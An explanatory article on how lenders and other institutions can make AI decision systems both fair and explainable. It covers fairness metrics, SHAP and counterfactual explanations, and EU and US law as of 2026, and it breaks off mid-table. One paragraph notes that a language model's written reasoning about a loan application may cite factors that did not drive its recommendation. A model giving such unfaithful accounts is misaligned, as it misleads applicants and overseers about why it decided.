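# Making AI decision systems both fair and explainable

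## What fairness and explainability mean for a decision system

Banks, employers, hospitals and welfare offices use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, extra care or a payment. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a program derives the decision rule from records of past cases instead of an official writing it. Such systems are commonly expected to be both fair and explainable. Fairness means, roughly, that a system should not disadvantage people because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin on which the law forbids discrimination. Explainability means that the people affected by a decision, and those responsible for it, can find out why it was made. A lender has to achieve both with the same model, but researchers have mostly studied them separately, as Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues note in *Taming the Triangle* (2025),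 a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy affect one another.

### From past loans to a decision

Take an invented lender with 1,000 past loans on file, 600 to people in group A and 400 to people in group B. The lender marked each loan good if the borrower repaid and bad if not. That mark is the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Group A has 360 good loans and group B has 120. The share of a group with a favourable label is its base rate, so the base rate is 60% in A and 30% in B. (Whether those numbers reflect the borrowers or the way the lender treated them is a separate matter, and a big one.)

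Each record also holds features: income, debts, years in the job, and postcode. A learning algorithm searches a large family of possible rules for one whose predictions match the recorded labels as closely as possible. The resulting rule usually produces a score. The lender's score runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how often loans with these features turn out good. A score of 70 means that about 70 in 100 people with that score repaid, but it does not establish whether any one of them will repay.

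The lender then picks a threshold and approves everyone above it. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains how to choose it. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best threshold is 50. Unequal costs move it. If a bad loan loses three times what a good loan earns, lending is profitable only above 75, because at 75 the gains from three good loans exactly cover the loss from one bad one. The invented lender uses a threshold of 50.

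To see how the model behaves, the lender runs it over the 1,000 old records and counts whom it would have approved.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 360 of 600 = 60% | 120 of 400 = 30% |
| Selection rate | 300 of 600 = 50% | 100 of 400 = 25% |
| True positive rate | 252 of 360 = 70% | 72 of 120 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 48 of 240 = 20% | 28 of 280 = 10% |
| Precision | 252 of 300 = 84% | 72 of 100 = 72% |

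The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The true positive rate is the share of people with a favourable label, such as those who repaid a loan, whom the system would have approved. The false positive rate is the same share among those who did not repay. Precision is the share of approved people who repaid. *Classification* warns that people who build models to predict default often call default the "positive" outcome, which swaps the meaning of false positives and false negatives.

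### Equal groups and similar people

Group fairness requires some rate of this kind to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. Choosing which rate to equalise is hard because some of these equalities are incompatible when base rates differ. Even when the chosen rate is equal, a group can still be treated badly. *Classification* describes a hypothetical company that hires at the same rate from two groups, but selects carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen hires do worse on average, so the company's own hiring practices give their group a bad track record.

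Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe a nastier version, in which a firm picks unqualified members of a group on purpose, to justify turning the group away later. Their remedy is individual fairness: treat similar people similarly. They assume a distance $d(x, y)$ between 0 and 1 that measures how unlike two people are for the task at hand. For a yes-or-no decision, where $p(x)$ is person x's chance of approval, their condition comes down to

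$$|p(x) - p(y)| \le d(x, y).$$

Two applicants at distance 0.05 could have approval chances of 62% and 58%, but not 80% and 40%. The condition also rules out a hard cutoff at 50, because applicants who score 49.9 and 50.1 are nearly identical but get opposite decisions. Dwork and colleagues therefore work with randomised decisions.

The condition needs a distance $d$ that measures how alike two loan applicants are, and Dwork and colleagues concede that obtaining one is among the most challenging parts of their proposal. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, perhaps set by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. They also prove that the condition guarantees nearly equal selection rates only when the two groups, taken as wholes, are close together under $d$. Groups A and B are not close together if the lender bases $d$ on recorded repayment.

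Group and individual fairness can conflict. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, states that strict group parity often requires treating similar individuals differently. The lender approves 400 people in all. Equal selection rates with the same total would mean approving 40% of each group, or 240 people in A and 160 in B. Sixty people in A would lose a loan and sixty in B would gain one. The lender may then refuse an applicant from A with a score of 55 while approving an applicant from B with a score of 45.

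Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the conflict in a case like this comes from unstated assumptions about what the decision is for and where the unfairness came from, not from the two principles themselves. Suppose the lender used to charge group B higher interest, and more of its borrowers defaulted as a result. Then an applicant who scores 45 in group B may be as reliable as one who scores 55 in group A, in which case individual fairness requires approving both. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) also treats the two principles as complementary. In its example of six loan applicants, acceptance rates should match across a protected attribute that is irrelevant to the loan, and applicants with the same essential attribute should get the same answer. This works because the example stipulates which attribute is essential. Binns seems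 right that the disagreement is mostly about what counts as similar, which the lender still has to decide before it sends out sixty refusals.

### Who asks for an explanation

The applicant with the 55 will want to know what happened, and so will other people, for other purposes. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) (XAI stands for "explainable AI") distinguishes five groups: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds managers and auditors, among others, and points out that needs also vary with expertise and context. For a lender, four roles matter most.

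The person affected by a decision can use an explanation to spot a mistake. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan textbook, describes a system that assessed sick people for a state-provided caregiver. An assessor entered that one person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. Nobody can object to an entry like that without knowing that it counted. The affected person can also use an explanation to argue that the rule itself is wrong, or to look for recourse, meaning steps she can take to obtain a favourable decision later.

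A case worker who is given a score must decide whether to accept it. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for interpreting explanations, says that such an expert may ask whether the prediction fits with knowledge of the field. If the case worker can see that a fisherman's score is low because his winter income is low, they have grounds to overrule it.

Auditors want to know whether the system as a whole complies with the law. For language models, *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) lists their requirements as log trails and reasoning about what would have changed the output. Developers want to find faults, and the same framework gives them attributions down to single tokens, the word fragments that such models process. A developer at the lender might find that the score depends on a branch code the lender is about to abolish, a detail that would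 not interest applicants.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* draws on the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg's argument that institutions require reasons because human minds are opaque and prone to bias. The paper uses this argument to answer the objection that software shouldn't have to explain its decisions because human loan officers can't fully explain theirs either. On this view, a lending model should be compared with the bureaucracy it replaces, including its written rules and appeals desk, rather than with one officer's mind.

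### Kinds of explanation

A model is interpretable if a person can read and apply its whole rule. For example, the lender could give two points for no missed payment in two years, two for debts below a third of income and one for three years in the same job, and approve anyone with three or more. An applicant with a clean payment record, heavy debts and a new job can work out that she has two points and will be refused. Short decision trees and rule lists are also interpretable, though Ferry and colleagues acknowledge that there is no firm definition of how short they must be. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models.

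Many models are too large to read. For those, a separate method has to produce an after-the-fact explanation. One common form is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how far it moved the decision. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, set out the best-known method, SHAP, which borrows from the theory of how to divide a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a model uses only income and debts. Its average score is 48, in line with the 480 good loans in 1,000, and one applicant scores 32. Knowing only her income, the expected score is 40. Knowing only her debts, it is 44. Income therefore costs her 8 points if it comes first (48 to 40) and 12 if it comes after debts (44 to 32), and SHAP takes the average, −10. The same sum for debts gives −6. Together they account for the whole drop of 16. With more features the averaging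 runs over every subset $S$ of the other features:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in $S$ are known, and $\phi_j$ is the number assigned to feature $j$.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to be favourable. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a refused mortgage applicant who asks why the bank turned her down and what she can do about it. An attribution such as "Your credit score was too low" answers only the first question. A counterfactual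 helps with the second, assuming the bank still uses the same model when she reapplies. The change it names is sufficient but not necessary, since saving more might have worked as well as earning more. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* objects that the useful counterfactual is the one that is easiest for the applicant, which the lender may not know.

A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can also write out its reasoning while it assesses an application. It might write that the applicant changed jobs twice this year, that her rent takes half her pay, and that the risk is therefore high. The model generates this text the same way it generates the recommendation, so even if the text reads like a case worker's note, the jobs and the rent may not have affected the recommendation.

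An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that drove the decision. If a model lowered an applicant's score because of her postcode but the rejection letter cites her debts, the letter is unfaithful, even if she does have debts and finds the explanation convincing. She may spend two years paying them off without removing the reason she was rejected. A points score is faithful by construction, as long as the lender actually uses it to decide, but the other kinds of explanation need checking.

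### Fair outcomes and a fair procedure

All the rates in the lender's table measure outcomes, but people also care how a decision was made. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* uses Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between two ways a procedure can be arbitrary. The decision maker may apply the rule inconsistently, so that the answer depends on the day or the clerk. Or the rule may be applied consistently but have no good reason behind it, as when a coach picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Software largely fixes the inconsistency, but it can still apply a rule that has no good reason behind it.

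Explanations let us examine a model's decision procedure directly. In an illustration by Popoola and Sheppard, two loan applicants who differ only in their group are both approved, but the attributions show that the model penalized debt more for one and rewarded income more for the other. In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure procedural fairness by pairing people with their closest match in the other group, computing SHAP attributions for both, and testing statistically whether the two sets differ. They interpret a p-value near 1 as a fair process. That interpretation is generous because a test on few pairs can easily miss a real difference. The method also relies on the attributions being faithful.

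In experiments on one synthetic and six real datasets, Wang and colleagues found that unbiased data and a fair process together gave fair outcomes. Bias in either one skewed the outcomes, with bias in the process having the stronger effect, and opposite biases could cancel out. When they trained models on biased data to equalise selection rates, the models did so by favouring the disadvantaged group. Wang and colleagues call such a process unfair, but Binns would presumably want to know what had gone wrong in the data before calling it unfair.

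### Does one requirement serve the other?

A lender that refuses everybody satisfies both fairness and explainability, because it treats all groups alike and anyone can understand the rule. Ferry and colleagues use a constant model of this kind to argue that fairness and readability are easy to achieve unless the model also has to be useful.

Now suppose the lender approves anyone who lives in one of five postcodes and has held a job for a year. The rule is easy to apply, and a reliable borrower from group B who is rejected can see exactly why. But most of group A lives in those postcodes and most of group B does not, so the postcode is a proxy, a feature that is not a protected attribute but carries information about one. The rule approves 90% of the good borrowers in A (324 of 360) and 30% of those in B (36 of 120).

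Suppose instead that the lender combines 500 decision trees into one score and adjusts the result until the selection rates match, approving 40% of each group (240 people in A and 160 in B). If a refused applicant asks why, the case worker can see only a score of 47 and can't explain it. An auditor also can't easily tell whether the lender chose the 160 people in B as carefully as the 240 in A.

Making the postcode rule fair might take so many extra conditions that nobody could read it any more, and simplifying the 500 trees enough to read them might remove the detail that kept the rates level. But Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, points out that many different models often predict about equally well, yet can differ greatly in fairness and readability. The lender would have to compare such models to find out whether one is both fair and readable.

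## What the law requires

Some of the models the invented lender could choose would be unlawful, however accurate. Anti-discrimination law limits whom the lender may turn away and on what grounds. Separate rules on personal data, consumer credit and AI determine what it must tell the people it refuses. Legislators wrote most of these rules at different times for different purposes, but a few laws both limit discrimination and require explanations. In 2026 the European Union and the United States each changed when, or whether, some of these rules apply.

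### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A lender may still automate such a decision if a contract with the applicant requires it, if legislation authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on the contract or consent, the applicant has the right to have a person intervene, to give her side and to contest the decision. She can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h).

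Both rights apply only if software made the decision alone, so a credit agency could argue that it only supplies a score and that the bank decides. SCHUFA, the largest German agency, argued this after a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA record. SCHUFA had told the applicant her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the firm receiving it "draws strongly" on it in granting or refusing a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation and the bank usually wouldn't have one to give.

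If the hypothetical lender buys its scores from an agency and refuses everyone below 50, the agency owes the explanation. The law is less clear if the lender computes the score itself and a case worker signs each refusal, because the judgment concerned a score that one firm passed to another. If the case worker has never overruled the score, the signature would be weak evidence that a human makes the decision.

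### What the explanation has to contain

An explanation of an automated decision must enable the person to understand and challenge it, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). In the case, which came from Vienna, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But the information that Dun & Bradstreet later gave the customer indicated a good credit standing.

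The judgment itself, the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), requires the firm to describe the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Handing over a formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every computing step, because most people could not follow either one. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the outcome, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. For the invented lender, a printout of 500 decision trees would fail this test. A statement that the applicant's debts lowered her score, and that lower debts would have brought it above 50, has a much better chance. (Drafting such a statement well is a separate problem.)

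EU law requires an explanation that is faithful in the sense used earlier. The firm must describe what it actually did, so giving an invented but plausible reason breaches the duty just as giving no explanation does.

The lender need not publish its model, but it can't refuse to discuss it just by claiming a trade secret. A firm that believes the information is secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests in that case. The judges also ruled out national laws that deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved.

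Consumer lenders now have a broader duty under Article 18 of Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. The article covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Applicants can request a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. They can also give their own view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. Article 18 also bars lenders from basing the assessment on specially protected data, such as health or ethnic origin, or on information from social networks.

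Article 6 of the same directive forbids discrimination in the conditions for obtaining credit, on grounds that include sex, race, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. It allows different conditions where objective criteria justify them. One law therefore imposes both duties on consumer lenders in the EU. The GDPR's preamble also mentions both an explanation and the prevention of discriminatory effects, but a preamble creates no duty of its own.

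### What counts as discrimination in the EU

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. A lender discriminates directly if it treats someone worse because of a protected attribute. It discriminates indirectly if a neutral-looking rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The Race Equality Directive (2000) applies both ideas to goods and services, including loans.

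Suppose groups A and B differ in ethnic origin, and the lender approves 50% of applicants in A and 25% in B. An applicant from B could use those figures to show a disadvantage, and the lender would then have to justify the score. It could point to the aim of making loans that people repay, but it would also have to show that the score is necessary for that aim, which is a demanding test. If another model predicts repayment about as well and refuses fewer people in B, the lender will struggle to show that it needed its own. Fazelpour suggests that such alternatives often exist, and a lender that never looked for them has a weak defence.

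Equalising the rates by openly using group membership is risky too. The scheme described earlier would refuse an applicant from A with a score of 55 and approve one from B with 45. That is direct discrimination unless it falls within the directive's exception for positive action, which covers measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. The exception lets member states adopt such measures, but it does not clearly allow a lender to create its own.

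Opacity can count against a firm accused of discrimination. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish equal-pay case, the CJEU held that if employees could not understand a pay system at all, and women earned less than men on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the court decided that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a refusal to disclose anything could help establish a presumption of discrimination. Neither case involved machine learning, but the reasoning carries over easily, and it gives a lender with an unreadable model a reason to prefer a readable one even where no law requires it.

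### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act (2024) adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide on public benefits. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it, though a lender that builds its own model is both.

The European Commission's *Article 10*, a consolidated text that includes the 2026 amendments, requires providers to examine training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against any they find. They must pay special attention where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when a lender learns only from the loans it approved. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Article 10 does not name a fairness measure or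 set an acceptable gap between groups, so providers have to look to discrimination law for the standard.

The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what the provider of an AI system tells the deployer in the instructions for use, which the applicant never receives. Two consecutive items are the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, "where applicable", and its performance for specific groups of people, "when appropriate". This is the closest the AI Act comes to joining the explainability and fairness requirements in a single provision.

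*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives a right to an explanation to anyone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output. That person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so for a loan the GDPR and the consumer credit directive come first. It probably matters more to a job applicant whom a human rejected after reading a software ranking.

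BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must let people challenge AI decisions effectively, because consumers can't contest discrimination without them. Explanations do help people challenge decisions based on a wrong entry or a suspicious factor. But an applicant from B who learns why she was refused doesn't learn about the 50% and 25% figures, and to claim indirect discrimination she needs evidence of the pattern across the 1,000 people. The 2026 amendments partly address this by letting public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law obtain a system's documentation through the authority that supervises the system.

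Those amendments also postponed many of the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit and hiring. The European Parliament and Council said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. The delay covers Articles 10 and 13, which are in Section 2, but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and keeps the general date of 2 August 2026.

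The right to an explanation formally applies already, but its practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies credit and hiring systems as high-risk is in Section 1, which does not apply until then. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already in use before that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could put its model into service in November 2027, leave the design unchanged and stay outside the Act. It is unclear whether retraining the model on new loans would count as a significant design change, which matters because lenders retrain regularly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

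### Using sensitive data to detect bias

The lender needs to know who belongs to which group to fill in the table of rates for A and B. If the groups are ethnic, the GDPR normally forbids processing that information because it is special category data, like data on health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so testing for a gap between men and women requires only an ordinary legal basis.

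Article 4a of the AI Act, which the Parliament and Council added in 2026, creates an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It replaces a narrower exception in Article 10 that covered only providers of high-risk systems. Deployers of those systems can now use the new exception too, as can providers and deployers of other AI systems. It has applied since the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, well before the duty to look for bias applies. For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a explicitly creates no obligation to test for bias.

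Six conditions apply. The lender must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit re-use and protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes. It must control and document access, and must not let other parties see the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must record why the processing was strictly necessary.

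Some of these conditions make good testing harder. An outside auditor who needs the ethnic origin of each borrower seems to be one of the "other parties" not allowed to have it. A lender that deletes the group data after fixing its model would also have to collect it again to check next year whether the fix lasted. Still, because of the exception, a European lender can no longer plausibly say that privacy law prevents it from testing for ethnic bias.

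In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the federal law on credit discrimination, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, except in mortgage lending and self-tests. Many lenders estimate race from surname and address instead, which adds errors to every rate they compute from those estimates.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction and entitles applicants to know why they were refused. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976, in the same amendments that extended the ban on discrimination, which had covered only sex and marital status, to race, religion, national origin and age. Legislators expected that having to give reasons would make it harder for lenders to discriminate.

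Under Regulation B, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It can't simply say that she failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

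These rules apply however complex the model is. The unfaithful letter described earlier cited an applicant's debts when her postcode had lowered her score. If the postcode was a principal reason, that letter breaks the law. A lawful letter would have to name the postcode, which would give her a reason to suspect a proxy, so the duty to explain helps enforce the duty not to discriminate. However, the lender does not have to tell her what would have changed the result, and in that respect an American letter can be less useful than the explanation the Vienna case requires.

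### Unequal outcomes without intent

Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a defendant can be liable for unjustified unequal outcomes without proof of intent. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that a power company could not require a high school diploma or test scores that disproportionately excluded Black workers and had not been shown to relate to the job. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business, and the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. As a rule of thumb, federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of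 adverse impact. The lender's 25% is half of 50%, so an employer with those rates would fall well below the four-fifths threshold.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise it and work towards eliminating it wherever possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission closed its pending disparate impact charges that September, and in December the Justice Department repealed its regulations applying the doctrine to recipients of federal funds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then removed it from Regulation B, in a rule that took effect in July 2026. Under that rule, a lender still breaks federal credit law if it deliberately uses postcodes as a stand-in for race, but not if it does so unknowingly.

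An agency cannot repeal a statute, so job applicants can still sue over disparate impact. Credit applicants are in a weaker position, because the 1974 act does not spell out the doctrine and courts may accept the Bureau's reading. States can also act. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, over alleged failures in both fairness and explanation. She alleged that the company's model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that the company had not always given refused applicants accurate reasons.

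Colorado tried to impose duties of both fairness and explanation on AI systems in general. Its 2024 act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", and required deployers to give people the principal reasons for adverse decisions. The legislature postponed the act to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care but keeps the duty to explain an adverse decision and the software's part in it, along with rights to correct wrong data and to ask for human review. Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies, but deployers do not have to look for bias in advance. New York City, by contrast, requires yearly bias audits of hiring software.

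### Mobley v. Workday

No general federal law obliges an American employer to tell rejected job applicants why it rejected them. This matters in the largest lawsuit over AI in hiring, which Derek Mobley brought in 2023 against Workday, a seller of recruitment software. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the software blocked him from over 100 jobs before employers considered him. In 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, accepted that a vendor could be liable as an agent of the employers using its software. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that she provisionally allowed other applicants to join an age discrimination claim in May 2025 and again refused to dismiss discrimination claims in June 2026.

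Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the latest filings, which date from 10 November 2026. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday asked the judge to reject those classes and break up the age group. It says it is a vendor and made none of the decisions in question. It also argues that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer enables and configures them separately.

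To belong to the group suing over age discrimination, applicants must show that the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did. Most rejected applicants have no way to know whether it did. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would entitle someone in their position to ask the employer what part the software played. In the United States, they have to sue first and hope the case produces the records. The court has not yet ruled on whether Workday's software discriminates.

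The table lists the main duties as of December 2026. The last column gives the evidence each rule seems to require, based on its wording, because few courts have yet applied these rules to machine learning.

| Duty | Who owes it | When it applies | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain an automated decision (GDPR, Articles 15 and 22) | The firm that decides, or an agency whose score it draws strongly on | Since 2018, for decisions by software alone | A plain account of which personal data counted and how |
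| Explain and review a credit assessment (Directive 2023/2225, Article 18) | Consumer lenders | Since 20 November 2026, if any automated processing of personal data is involved | A clear explanation on request, and records of human reviews |
| Avoid direct and indirect discrimination in credit (EU) | Lenders | Now | Approval rates by group, and proof that the criteria are necessary |
| Examine data for bias (AI Act, Article 10) | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 | Records of the checks, the findings and the corrections |
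| Supply instructions for use (AI Act, Article 13) | Providers, to deployers | From 2 December 2027 | Instructions covering how to interpret outputs and, where appropriate, performance by group |
| Explain the AI system's role (AI Act, Article 86) | Deployers | Formally since 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect before 2 December 2027 | An account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
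| Protect sensitive data in bias tests (AI Act, Article 4a) | Whoever runs the test | Since 27 July 2026 | Written reasons why other data would not do, access records and proof of deletion |
| State specific reasons for refusal (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | US lenders | Now, with notice within 30 days of a completed application | The principal factors that the model actually used |
| Avoid intentional discrimination in credit (same act) | US lenders | Now | Evidence that neither a protected attribute nor a deliberate proxy drove the decision |
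| Avoid unjustified disparate impact in hiring (US) | Employers, and possibly their vendors | Now, mainly through private lawsuits | Selection rates by group, proof of job-relatedness and a search for alternatives |
| Explain adverse decisions (Colorado, SB 26-189) | Deployers | From 1 January 2027 | A plain description of the decision and the software's role, with correction and human review on offer |

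## Choosing a fairness measure

Every row of the lender's table shows a gap between group A and group B, and someone could reasonably complain about any of them. The lender usually can't close every gap, so it has to choose which one to close. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 109 fairness measures, and the five below are among the best known.

In the formulas, $Y=1$ means the borrower repays, $\hat{Y}=1$ means the lender approves the loan, $G$ is the group and $R$ is the score. For example, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G)$ is the share of a group's repaying borrowers whom the lender approves.

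| Measure | What must be equal in both groups | Lender's figures (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G)$, the selection rate | 50%, 25% |
| Equal opportunity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G)$, the true positive rate | 70%, 60% |
| Equalized odds | The true positive rate and $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G)$, the false positive rate | 70%, 60% and 20%, 10% |
| Predictive parity | $P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G)$, the precision | 84%, 72% |
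| Calibration | $P(Y=1 \mid R=r, G)$, at every score $r$ | Equal, if a score of 70 means 70 good loans in 100 in each group |

### What each measure is good for

Demographic parity suits the complaint that people in group B hardly ever get loans. It needs no repayment records, so *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it where the label is untrustworthy. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. (The next section asks whether the lender can trust its own records.)

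Demographic parity is a poor choice if the records are sound and the base rates really differ. If the lender could foresee exactly who would repay, it would approve 360 people in A and 120 in B, or 60% and 30%, which violates demographic parity. To approve the same total at equal rates, it would have to turn away 72 people in A who would repay and lend to 72 in B who would not. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object to demographic parity for this reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They add that the careless selection described earlier can happen by accident when a lender has few records from one group. Dwork and colleagues point out that equal rates for whole groups can also hide unequal rates within them. For instance, all of B's approvals might go to men.

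Equal opportunity is meant to help applicants from group B who would have repaid but were refused. It requires the lender to approve the same share of good borrowers in both groups, so the lender would have to approve 84 of B's 120 good borrowers instead of 72 to match the 70% in group A. A perfect predictor always meets this requirement. But equal opportunity places no limit on loans to people who will default, so it is a bad fit where a failed loan ruins the borrower.

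Equalized odds extends equal opportunity by also requiring equal error rates across groups among people who should not be selected. It matters most where both kinds of mistake hurt the person concerned, as with a medical treatment that cures the sick and harms the healthy. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed both measures, also found a serious limit to them. They constructed two hypothetical lending scores. One combines the applicant's financial record with her group, which looks like profiling. The other uses only her wealth, which happens to differ between groups. Both scores fail equalized odds, and the statistics linking score, group and repayment are identical, so no test that uses only those three things can tell the scores apart. Fairness testing therefore also needs an explanation of which features the model uses, and someone to judge what those features stand for.

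Predictive parity suits a bank manager who wants approved applicants in each group to be equally likely to repay, but it is a misleading test of whether the lender applied the same standard to everyone. Everyone faced the same threshold of 50, yet precision is 84% in A and 72% in B because those approved in A scored further above the threshold on average. The higher precision in A therefore does not show that the lender was stricter with that group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality. The usual legal and economic idea of fairness concerns people just above or below the threshold, while precision and error rates are averages that include people far from it.

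Calibration matters to the case worker who reads the score. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out that a decision maker would have an incentive to treat groups differently if the same score meant different risks in each. However, a calibrated score can still be a poor one. The lender could give everyone in A a 60 and everyone in B a 30. Both scores would be correct on average, and with a threshold of 50 the lender would approve everyone in A and nobody in B.

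### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, a property called predictive parity. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings were correct, and that predictive parity made unequal error rates unavoidable because the two groups reoffended at different rates. In the paper's data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended.

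Her argument carries over to loans. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$. It contains $Np$ good borrowers, and the lender approves a share TPR of them. For each good loan it approves, it also approves (1 − precision)/precision bad ones. At 80% precision, that is one bad loan for every four good ones. Dividing the approved bad loans by all $N(1-p)$ bad loans gives the false positive rate:

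$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{TPR}$$

Now suppose that the lender buys a better model, with precision and true positive rate both at 80% in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers | 360 of 600 | 120 of 400 |
| Good borrowers approved | 288 | 96 |
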